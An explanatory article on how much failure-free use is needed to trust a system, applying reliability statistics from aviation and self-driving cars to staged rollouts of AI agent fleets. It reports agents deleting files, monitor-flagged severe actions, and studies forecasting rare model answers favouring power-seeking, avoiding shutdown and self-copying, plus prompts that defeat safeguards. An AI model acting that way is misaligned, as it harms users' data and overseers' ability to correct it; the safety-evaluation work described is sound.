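If a model's error is steady, the analyst can correct for it. For example, if 30% of past failures came within the time for which the model predicted a 10% chance of failure, the analyst treats the model's next 10% as 30%. Brocklehurst found this recalibration useful, particularly when all the available models were wrong. The Jelinski–Moranda model, an older relative of Goel–Okumoto that also treats all faults as equal, is often too optimistic. Treating faults as equal would produce this optimism, because it assumes that late fixes improve reliability as much as early ones.

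These checks need a series of observed failures. Brocklehurst therefore considers the methods suitable for systems with modest reliability requirements, but says they can show only that a system is not good enough when it is meant to fail extremely rarely. OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks produced flags at severity 3, which an analyst could use to test a reliability growth model, but none at severity 4.

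## How much trouble-free use shows that a failure is rare?

There were no severity-4 flags in OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks. A clean record like this puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero, because a sample of this size can easily miss a rare failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

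e^(−np) = 0.05

np = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, n tasks in a row without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

For OpenAI's replay, the limit is 3/54,218, or about one task in 18,000. A fleet running 100,000 tasks a day at that rate would have five or six severity-4 failures a day. The three agents each deleted no files in 3,840 runs, but their deletion rates could still be as high as one in 1,280. That is not far below the rate of one in 853 for all eight agents together.

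Ruling out lower rates takes proportionally more clean tasks:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 100,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82 years |

Suppose the first stage of a rollout is 280,000 tasks, a little under three days' work for this fleet, and the agent wipes a database once in a million tasks on average. The chance that it does so at least once during the stage is 1 − e^(−0.28), or 24%. About three times out of four, the developer would see no wipes in the first stage and could conclude only that the rate was below about one in 93,000.

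An agent also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million tasks without a failure. For a 90% chance, it needs a failure rate of about one in 28 million. A single failure raises the number of tasks needed from 3 million to 4.7 million.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that come to light only through unprompted reports after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance tells companies to divide three by the number of patients in the trials where nobody had the side effect, rather than work out its frequency from those reports. A developer could likewise calculate the limit on how often an agent fails in a particular way from a set of checked tasks, rather than from users'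 complaints.

The rule holds only if the agent stays the same, future tasks resemble past ones, someone notices every failure, and the tasks are independent. If tasks come in batches of ten near-copies, 3 million of them may provide only as much evidence as 300,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be ten times as high. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which even small departures from independence made a significant difference.

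### Rates too low to test

Some systems must meet targets near the bottom of that table. A common requirement for critical airliner systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

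In the same year, Butler and Finelli worked out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. Even then, one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

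Butler and Finelli also used records of six programs from an earlier experiment to ask whether a reliability growth model could shorten the test. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault has to cause a failure before anyone can fix it, and failures would by then be so rare that the wait would be about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures already assume that the model stays accurate down to the target failure rate, so a better model would not remove the problem.

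Butler and Finelli did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in service and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the whole test takes about 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. The exception is more relevant to agents, since a developer can run thousands of simulated tasks at once without risking any user's files. But the simulated tasks would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to judge each result. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often makes a test slower than real operation.

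Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with a clean record of length t₀ will run for a further t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a million tasks without a failure, the chance of completing another million without one is 50%, and the chance of completing another ten million is 9%. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more. The formula can also give a confidence horizon, which is how much further a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds the accepted limit.

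Fixing faults does not remove the need for a long period of trouble-free use. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except to run the system for a long time after the fix.

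### 275 million miles

Fatal road accidents happen much more often than once per billion hours, but they are still too rare for a test fleet to measure their rate. In 2013, American traffic accidents killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used this figure to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was lower than that of human drivers. The rule of three gives 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report was published.

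Estimating the rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Less severe events take far less driving to assess. Reported injuries occur about 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate. But Kalra and Paddock call such figures a theoretical lower bound, because real cars will injure some people during testing. They conclude that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries.

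### Evidence from before deployment

Before a test, engineers usually know how the system was designed, what checks it has passed and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and is then updated with the test results. The prior matters little if the test produces many failures, but it can largely determine the answer if the test produces none. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

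Specifying a full prior also requires more knowledge than most people have. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a failure rate is below some value, but no reason to prefer one distribution over another below that value. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. Many distributions fit that part, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

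Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that the cars meet an engineering goal, a death rate of ε or lower. The claim to be shown is that the rate is below p, which is higher than ε. If nobody dies in n miles, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest just above p, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. The confidence after n miles is then

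θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1−θ)e^(−pn)]

To reach a required confidence c, the cars have to drive

n = ln[c(1−θ) / ((1−c)θ)] / (p−ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and the goal to a hundredth of that. They report the mileages for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the other figures in this table. The last column is for an agent whose developer aimed for a failure rate of one in 100 million and wants to show that the rate is below one in a million.

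| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed | Clean agent tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

So the requirement drops from 275 million miles to 69 million only for someone who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The driving has to raise their confidence by only five percentage points. Someone who starts at 95% needs no driving, and someone who starts at 10% needs more than RAND's 275 million miles.

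Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate even with strong prior confidence. A developer who was already 90% sure of meeting an engineering goal of one failure in 100 billion tasks would still need about 750 million tasks without a failure, or 21 years at 100,000 a day, to show a rate below one in a billion. No amount of failure-free use can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has not said how likely such rates are.

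One failure can undo most of the benefit. With 90% prior confidence in a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues find that a single death raises this to 3.9 billion. In the least favourable case, cars that meet the goal almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the cars being tested do not meet it.

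Whether 90% is a reasonable starting point depends on the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short history justifies only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded on all n previous products, an observer who knows nothing else should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n+1)/(n+2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes and no failures, and a product counts as a success only if it is known to have met the target.

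Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety systems that do not rely on machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. An agent's sandbox might serve the same purpose. A developer could be fairly sure that an agent will not delete files outside one folder if a small, well-checked program blocks it, but much less sure if the only safeguard is the model's training.

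Updates weaken the evidence too. Suppose a first version has driven its required 69 million clean miles and the company replaces it. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain it is no worse. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to think the new version meets the engineering goal, only a belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city, and by analogy when an agent moves to a new kind of task.

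A prior is also conservative only for a particular question. Salako and Muhammad give the general solution for the chance that a system will get through its next m tasks without a failure, and the least favourable prior for that question differs from the one used here. Zhao and colleagues show that using one question's least favourable prior to answer another can give too optimistic a result.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

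All these methods record only whether a task failed, not how close it came to failing. Language models can provide more information because they choose their words partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply one time in 10,000, and a developer can estimate that probability by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's word probabilities.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures in deployments much larger than the test. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise predictably as the sample grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and under their forecasting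 model it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹, so a model that had looked safe in testing would fail on that last query about one time in ten.

They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the points to fall on a straight line. They extend this line to make the forecast.

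One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

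The method also predicted how often a developer's instructions would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. These predictions were off by a factor of about 11 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

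Their longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, for example, from 100 queries to 90,000. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would require a test set that large.

Measuring a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. The method samples from the altered model and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough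 to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model and repeatedly shifts the samples towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording greatly changed how likely a model was to give a harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. On one question, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A low probability for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of a low probability for other phrasings of the same request.

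Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But this was an easy test. The split was random and each question had 25 versions, so almost every question in the second group had a near-copy in the first. The second group was also only a little over twice as large. They tested only single questions and answers, and leave longer conversations and agents to future work.

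Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a kind that reliably defeats the model's safeguards. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. The line fitted to the test describes only the common kinds of prompt, so the forecast misses these failures.

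Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real users' prompts that had been labelled toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had mostly been too high, probably in part because another model had written all their queries for a given substance from the same instruction, so the queries would include few rare kinds.

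Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password, and by a factor of 14 for a simple agent avoiding traps in a maze. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3. They tested the trained models only on the kinds of input covered in training, so the method may not help with a kind of failure that nobody anticipated.

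## How fast can a fleet grow without outrunning the evidence?

Showing that a system almost never fails can take more use than any developer can manage before release. To decide only on the next stage of a rollout, a developer can instead estimate how likely the system is to get through that stage without a serious failure. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) base a method they call confidence bootstrapping on this estimate. Some initial confidence justifies a small amount of use. If that goes well, confidence rises and justifies more use, and so on. Their main example is self-driving cars, but they say the argument can apply to the early deployment of any system.

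A mishap, the event to be avoided, might be a fatal crash, any accident, or a near-accident such as breaking a set safety margin. For an agent, it might be a failure in the worst severity class, such as wiping a company's database. The method suits events that a good system should not cause at all during the period, so it would be no use for the severity-3 actions that OpenAI's monitor flagged about once in 1,600 tasks.

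### From a clean record to a horizon

The method starts from P, the prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, and T, the mishap-free exposure so far. It gives a confidence horizon of kT, where k depends on P and on the accepted chance of a mishap.

If the system has a dangerous fault, nobody knows how often that fault causes mishaps. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it uses whichever failure rate gives the worst forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst case for this question is always a single rate rather than a spread of rates.

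Let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through exposure T without a mishap. Its chance of getting through T and then a further kT is x^(k+1). A fault-free system is certain to get through both. The chance of a clean future, given the clean past, is therefore

R = [P + (1−P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1−P)x]

If x is close to 0, the fault causes mishaps so often that the clean record practically rules it out. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably stay hidden in future too. The lowest value of R lies in between, where its slope is zero:

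k(1−P)x^(k+1) + (k+1)Px^k = P

At that point, R equals (k+1)x^k. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, x is 0.69 and R is 6 × 0.69⁵, or 0.94. Suppose a developer was 90% sure that an agent had no dangerous fault, and the agent then completed a million tasks without a mishap. The developer can now be at least 94% sure that the next five million tasks will be free of mishaps too. This figure assumes the worst case, in which any dangerous fault causes a mishap about once in 2.7 million tasks. Such a fault has a 69% chance of staying hidden for the first million tasks and an 84% chance of appearing in the next five million.

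Prior confidence makes a large difference. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate can be 95% sure of only another 53,000 tasks without a failure after the same million.

These rows from Bishop and colleagues' results show how much prior confidence each horizon requires:

| Further use as a multiple of past use (k) | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
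|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

A record without mishaps helps most when the next stage of use is small relative to past use. To be 95% sure of repeating the past amount of use without a mishap, an assessor needs to start with 82% confidence. For a hundred times that amount, they need to start with about 95%, so the record adds almost nothing.

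The horizon is also sensitive to P. At 95% confidence, lowering P from 0.92 to 0.90 cuts the horizon from five times past use to three times. Few developers could justify choosing one of these values over the other. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a method by its track record, a P of 0.92 would require eleven earlier products, all free of dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo add that nobody can be certain that earlier products were fault-free, only that people examined them closely and used them for a long time without trouble.

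They also warn that a prior can look cautious and still give an optimistic forecast. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system is fault-free and assumes that, if it is faulty, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average faulty system would then fail on half its tasks, so a thousand clean tasks would rule out nearly all of those failure rates. The assessor would then put the chance of a mishap in the next 5,000 tasks at about one in 11,000, compared with 6% in the worst case.

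### From tasks to months

The horizon is an amount of use, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If an agent has a horizon of 500,000 tasks, a fleet running 10,000 tasks a day will reach it in 50 days, or in five days if the developer expands the fleet tenfold.

For a fleet of constant size, exposure is proportional to time, so the horizon is k times as long as the clean record. If k is 5, two clean months of a pilot support the next ten. After five clean years, a mine that plans to use the same driverless trucks for 30 years could be confident about the remaining 25.

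A growing fleet gets less time from the same record. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and each one starts work immediately. The fleet is then proportional to the time t since production began, and total exposure is proportional to t². The horizon h ends when total exposure reaches k+1 times its present value:

(t + h)² = (k+1)t²

h = (√(k+1) − 1)t

With k at 5, the horizon is 1.45 times the length of the record, so a clean year supports about another 17 months. This result holds for any constant production rate. The formula ignores exposure from any earlier pilot, which soon becomes small compared with the growing fleet's exposure.

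### When production steps up

A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon immediately, even though the system and its record are unchanged. After five years of linear growth with k at 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then doubles production, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. If it quadruples production, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes three more clean years to return to 7.2. A company that plans the increase in advance should count the extra vehicles as soon as the horizon reaches the date of the increase, so its horizon starts falling earlier and falls more gradually.

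Bishop and colleagues give a more detailed example of the move from a pilot to production. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which is 120 vehicle-months. With k at 5, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or another ten years for the five vehicles. At month 24, the manufacturer starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the horizon drops from ten years to ten months before it starts to recover.

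Their remedy is to add vehicles more slowly at first. If the manufacturer adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, but the fleet has 84 fewer vehicles in service at month 36 than it would without phasing. The manufacturer has to decide whether about five more months of assurance are worth that delay.

### Growth that doubles every month

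Software fleets can grow faster than factories can build vehicles, because running another copy requires only computing power. In the slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini notes that a clean record can sustain the same level of confidence as a fleet grows exponentially. For example, if one clean vehicle-year supports five more, and those five are also clean, the total of six supports another 30.

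Bishop and colleagues do not give a formula for this case. The following derivation is not theirs, but it uses the same reasoning as their linear case. If a fleet grows exponentially at a rate g, its size is proportional to e^(gt). After the first few months, its total past exposure is very nearly proportional to e^(gt) too. The horizon again ends when total exposure reaches k+1 times its present value:

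e^(gh) = k+1

h = ln(k+1)/g

The length of the record, t, has dropped out. A fleet that doubles every month has a g of ln 2, or 0.69 per month, so with k at 5 the horizon is 1.79/0.69, or about 2.6 months. It stays there however long the clean record grows:

| Length of clean record | Horizon with a constant fleet | Horizon with linear growth | Horizon with monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30 months | 8.7 months | 2.6 months |
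| 12 months | 60 months | 17.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 24 months | 120 months | 34.8 months | 2.6 months |

More prior confidence doesn't help much. At the 95% level, raising P from 0.92 to 0.93 doubles k to 10 but extends the horizon only to 3.5 months. Slower growth helps more. With k at 5, the developer can keep a 12-month horizon and still let the fleet grow sixfold in a year, or about 16% a month.

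In this model, the chance that a fault has caused a mishap depends only on how much people have used the system. A slower rollout therefore makes a faulty system no safer per task and delays a mishap without preventing it, but the delay gives the developer more time to look for the fault in other ways.

### An unchanged system with no mishaps

Like any inference from a clean record, the calculation requires that the system and its operational profile stay the same. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that developers often update cars for the general public, so the model would cover only the short periods between updates unless the developer could show convincingly that each new version was no worse than the last.

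A small pilot may also have a different profile from the fleet that follows it, since a single test car can't visit every region where the fleet will drive.

Records made under supervision are hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor. The same problem arises when a user rejects an agent's proposed action.

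Salako and Muhammad also found that relying on logs that record failures without their type can be dangerous. A monitor fails both when it brakes for no reason and when it misses a hazard, and an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can be too optimistic even when trying to use the data cautiously.

The record must also contain no mishaps. A single mishap proves that the system was not fault-free, which reduces P to zero and removes the basis for the forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the design fault, and the repaired product needs a new assessment. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that if a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning.

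The argument is weaker for a large fleet, because even an acceptable system will eventually have a mishap. If one mishap per 100 million tasks is acceptable, an agent with exactly that rate has a 10% chance of causing one in its first 10 million tasks and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. After one mishap, the developer can't easily tell whether the agent is acceptable but unlucky or ten times worse than required, and the 2022 method provides no way to decide.

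Salako and Muhammad filled part of this gap in 2025 with a solution that gives the worst-case chance of future operation without failures, even when the record already contains some. The assessor has to state how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges, as well as how likely the system is to be fault-free.

### When zero faults is not credible

Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for a machine with a simple job in a controlled place, such as a crane in a factory or a driverless metro train. They do not expect a high P for cars on public roads, where the hazards are more varied and the software depends heavily on machine learning. Even expensive checking of conventional software has missed serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was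 certain to destroy the rocket.

For complex systems, they replace zero faults with a very low bound on the failure rate, q_S. P becomes the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most q_S. The earlier values of k still hold approximately if the future period is short enough that a system failing at the rate q_S would add very little risk.

In their example, the developer of a small test fleet is 80% sure that the cars will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the test will be free of accidents. That gives a k of 3. The developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If nothing goes wrong, the cars have completed 13 vehicle-months and have a horizon of another 39, or 4.3 months for a fleet of nine. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so a fleet that only just meets the bound has a 1%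 chance of an accident in its first 100 vehicle-months, which is small compared with the 10% the developer accepts.

The approximation fails as the fleet grows. Over N future tasks, the worst-case chance of having no mishap can never exceed

(1−q_S)^N

If q_S is one in 1,000, the forecast stays at one in 1,000 even after a billion tasks without a failure. Bishop and colleagues describe this result as neither useful nor credible.

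A large fleet of agents would reach this limit quickly. Suppose a developer is completely certain that an agent causes no more than one mishap per 10 million tasks, and will accept a 5% chance of a mishap. The horizon is then at most about 510,000 tasks, which a fleet running a million tasks a day would complete in about half a day. A horizon of 30 days would require a bound of about one mishap per 600 million tasks. To lower the bound, the developer needs other kinds of evidence, such as much more extensive simulation or proofs of particular safety properties. Bishop and colleagues leave open how far such evidence could extend the method.

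### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to justifying public risk through bootstrapping by exposure, which means using early mishap-free testing to justify more testing. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argued that this puts road users at undue risk, and that also arguing that the system is "probably perfect" does not solve the problem. Phased releases of updates have the same weakness. In the slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he rejected the idea that bootstrapping can make it safe to test cars without a driver.

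The objection is strongest at the start of use. When T is zero, the horizon kT is also zero, so a clean record can't justify the first trip or task. The decision to allow it depends entirely on what the developer knew beforehand, and the people nearby bear the risk if the developer was wrong.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how large this early risk can be. Suppose a manufacturer claims that an aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight. An assessor is 99% sure that the claim is true, and thinks that if it is false the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. The upper limit on the risk of the next flight is then

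0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is about 10,000 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A stricter claim held with the same confidence would barely change it. Clean use lowers the worst-case estimate slowly. An assessor who is 80% sure that the risk is below one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 clean flights to bring that estimate down to one in 10,000.

Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Koopman and Wagner (2020) had already described a similar approach in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Before release, the developer does as much testing and simulation as is practicable, follows established engineering standards and shows that the expected safety is acceptable. They require this judgement of acceptable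 safety even for a small pilot. After release, the developer uses feedback to reduce the remaining uncertainty, which depends on the developer taking safety seriously.

They accept that this uncertainty will be large. Even 100 million miles of road data will miss many of the events that each happen about once in 100 million miles. There may be so many different events of this kind that the fleet meets one or another of them far more often.

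The feedback comes from safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. They include near misses, so the developer can correct a problem before anyone is hurt. Koopman and Wagner say developers should not wait for several fatal crashes before acting, or set a low standard for the first release and count on updates to fix the bugs.

A developer might claim in a safety case that a sandbox prevents the agent from changing anything outside one folder. If the agent changes a harmless file elsewhere, the claim is false and the developer has a reason to stop the rollout. A developer who counted only destroyed databases would still have recorded no failures, and the formula would keep extending the horizon.

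The two approaches are closer than Koopman's criticism suggests. Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments and present their work as a mathematical form of the continuing assurance that Koopman recommends. Their method combines exposure with a value of P that has to come from evidence about the design and its verification, which is what a safety case contains. They also let an assessor count potential accidents as mishaps, which would add near misses to the record.

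The model addresses part of the objection by quantifying the risk of each stage and showing when a planned expansion is too fast for the evidence. It also bounds the total risk, because a fault-free system never causes a mishap. If P is justified, the chance of a mishap over the system's life is at most 1−P, however many stages there are. Strigini argues that decision makers can therefore limit the risk to the public, although the vendor may still have to ground or recall a fleet if the initial judgement was badly wrong.

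The model can't determine whether P is justified, or whether the people exposed to the risk should have to accept it. Overestimating P can make the risk look much smaller than it is. Suppose a developer puts P at 0.92 and runs the fleet for five times its past exposure, expecting at most a 5% chance of a mishap. If the pre-deployment evidence supported a P of only 0.5, the chance could be as high as 35%.

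## How much harm does a slow fix add while a fleet is growing?

Confidence bootstrapping ends at the first mishap, but in practice engineers usually fix the fault and the system stays in use. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated the expected number of failures and accidents over a fleet's whole life if engineers respond to every failure this way.

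Bishop compares the reliability that tests can demonstrate with the actual safety record of airliners. Realistic testing can usually show only that software fails less than once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They had about 40 accidents a year from all causes. Bishop argues that assessors can claim a higher level of safety than tests alone support if they also count fixes made after failures and the backups that stop a failure from becoming an accident.

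### Failures until the fix

Suppose a fault causes a failure somewhere in the fleet. Engineers have some chance of diagnosing the fault from that failure, and some chance of then repairing it correctly. The chance that a failure leads to a successful fix is

p_fix = p_diag × p_repair

If the attempt doesn't work, the fault stays in every copy until it causes another failure and the engineers try again. With p_fix at 0.5, they remove half of all faults after one failure, another quarter after two, and so on. The average number of failures per fault is 1/p_fix, which is two in this case. N dangerous faults can therefore be expected to cause at most this many failures over the fleet's life:

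N/p_fix

The limit assumes that use stops after each failure until the engineers have finished their attempt, as when airlines ground an aircraft type. It then holds for a fleet of any size and any speed of growth. A larger fleet has its failures sooner, but the engineers need the same number of them to find the fault. The failure rate drops out for the same reason. (Bishop and Bloomfield's N/(eT), by contrast, limits the failure rate after a given amount of use.)

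This makes the limit useful when engineers have misjudged the failure rate, for instance because the specification missed something about the real world. Bishop added in a mailing-list post, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (2016), that the argument is not sensitive to changes in the operational profile. Most of the other models need the profile to stay the same. But N has to include every dangerous fault that users might ever encounter, so a developer who gives an agent new kinds of task has to count the faults that only those tasks would expose.

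If p_acc is the chance that a failure becomes an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most

N × p_acc / p_fix

Bishop's example is a hypothetical piece of avionics with one dangerous fault. A failure leads to a successful fix only 10% of the time, because engineers have to reconstruct what happened in flight from recordings. Only one failure in 1,000 becomes an accident, because the aircraft has standby systems and a pilot. The expected number of failures across the fleet is therefore at most ten, and the expected number of accidents at most 0.01, which means about a 1% chance at most that the fault ever causes an accident.

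A tenfold improvement in any one of these numbers cuts the expected number of accidents tenfold, so a developer can improve whichever is cheapest to improve. Bishop suggests that sending more data to the flight recorder might cost less than finding more faults before release. More complete logs of an agent's actions could help in the same way. If they raised p_fix from 0.1 to 0.5, the limit would fall from ten failures per fault to two.

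### Adding the delay

Operators often keep a fleet running while engineers work on a fix. The fix delay is the time from a fault's first failure until every copy has a working fix. Bishop's version, Δ, is the time it takes to diagnose and repair the fault after a failure, during which it can cause more failures.

Let τ(t) be the fleet's total hours of use by time t, and λ the upper limit on its failure rate. The calculation first finds the time t_fail at which the fleet would reach the original limit:

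λτ(t_fail) = N/p_fix

It then lets the fleet run for a further Δ. As long as the fleet is not shrinking, the expected number of failures is at most

λτ(t_fail + Δ)

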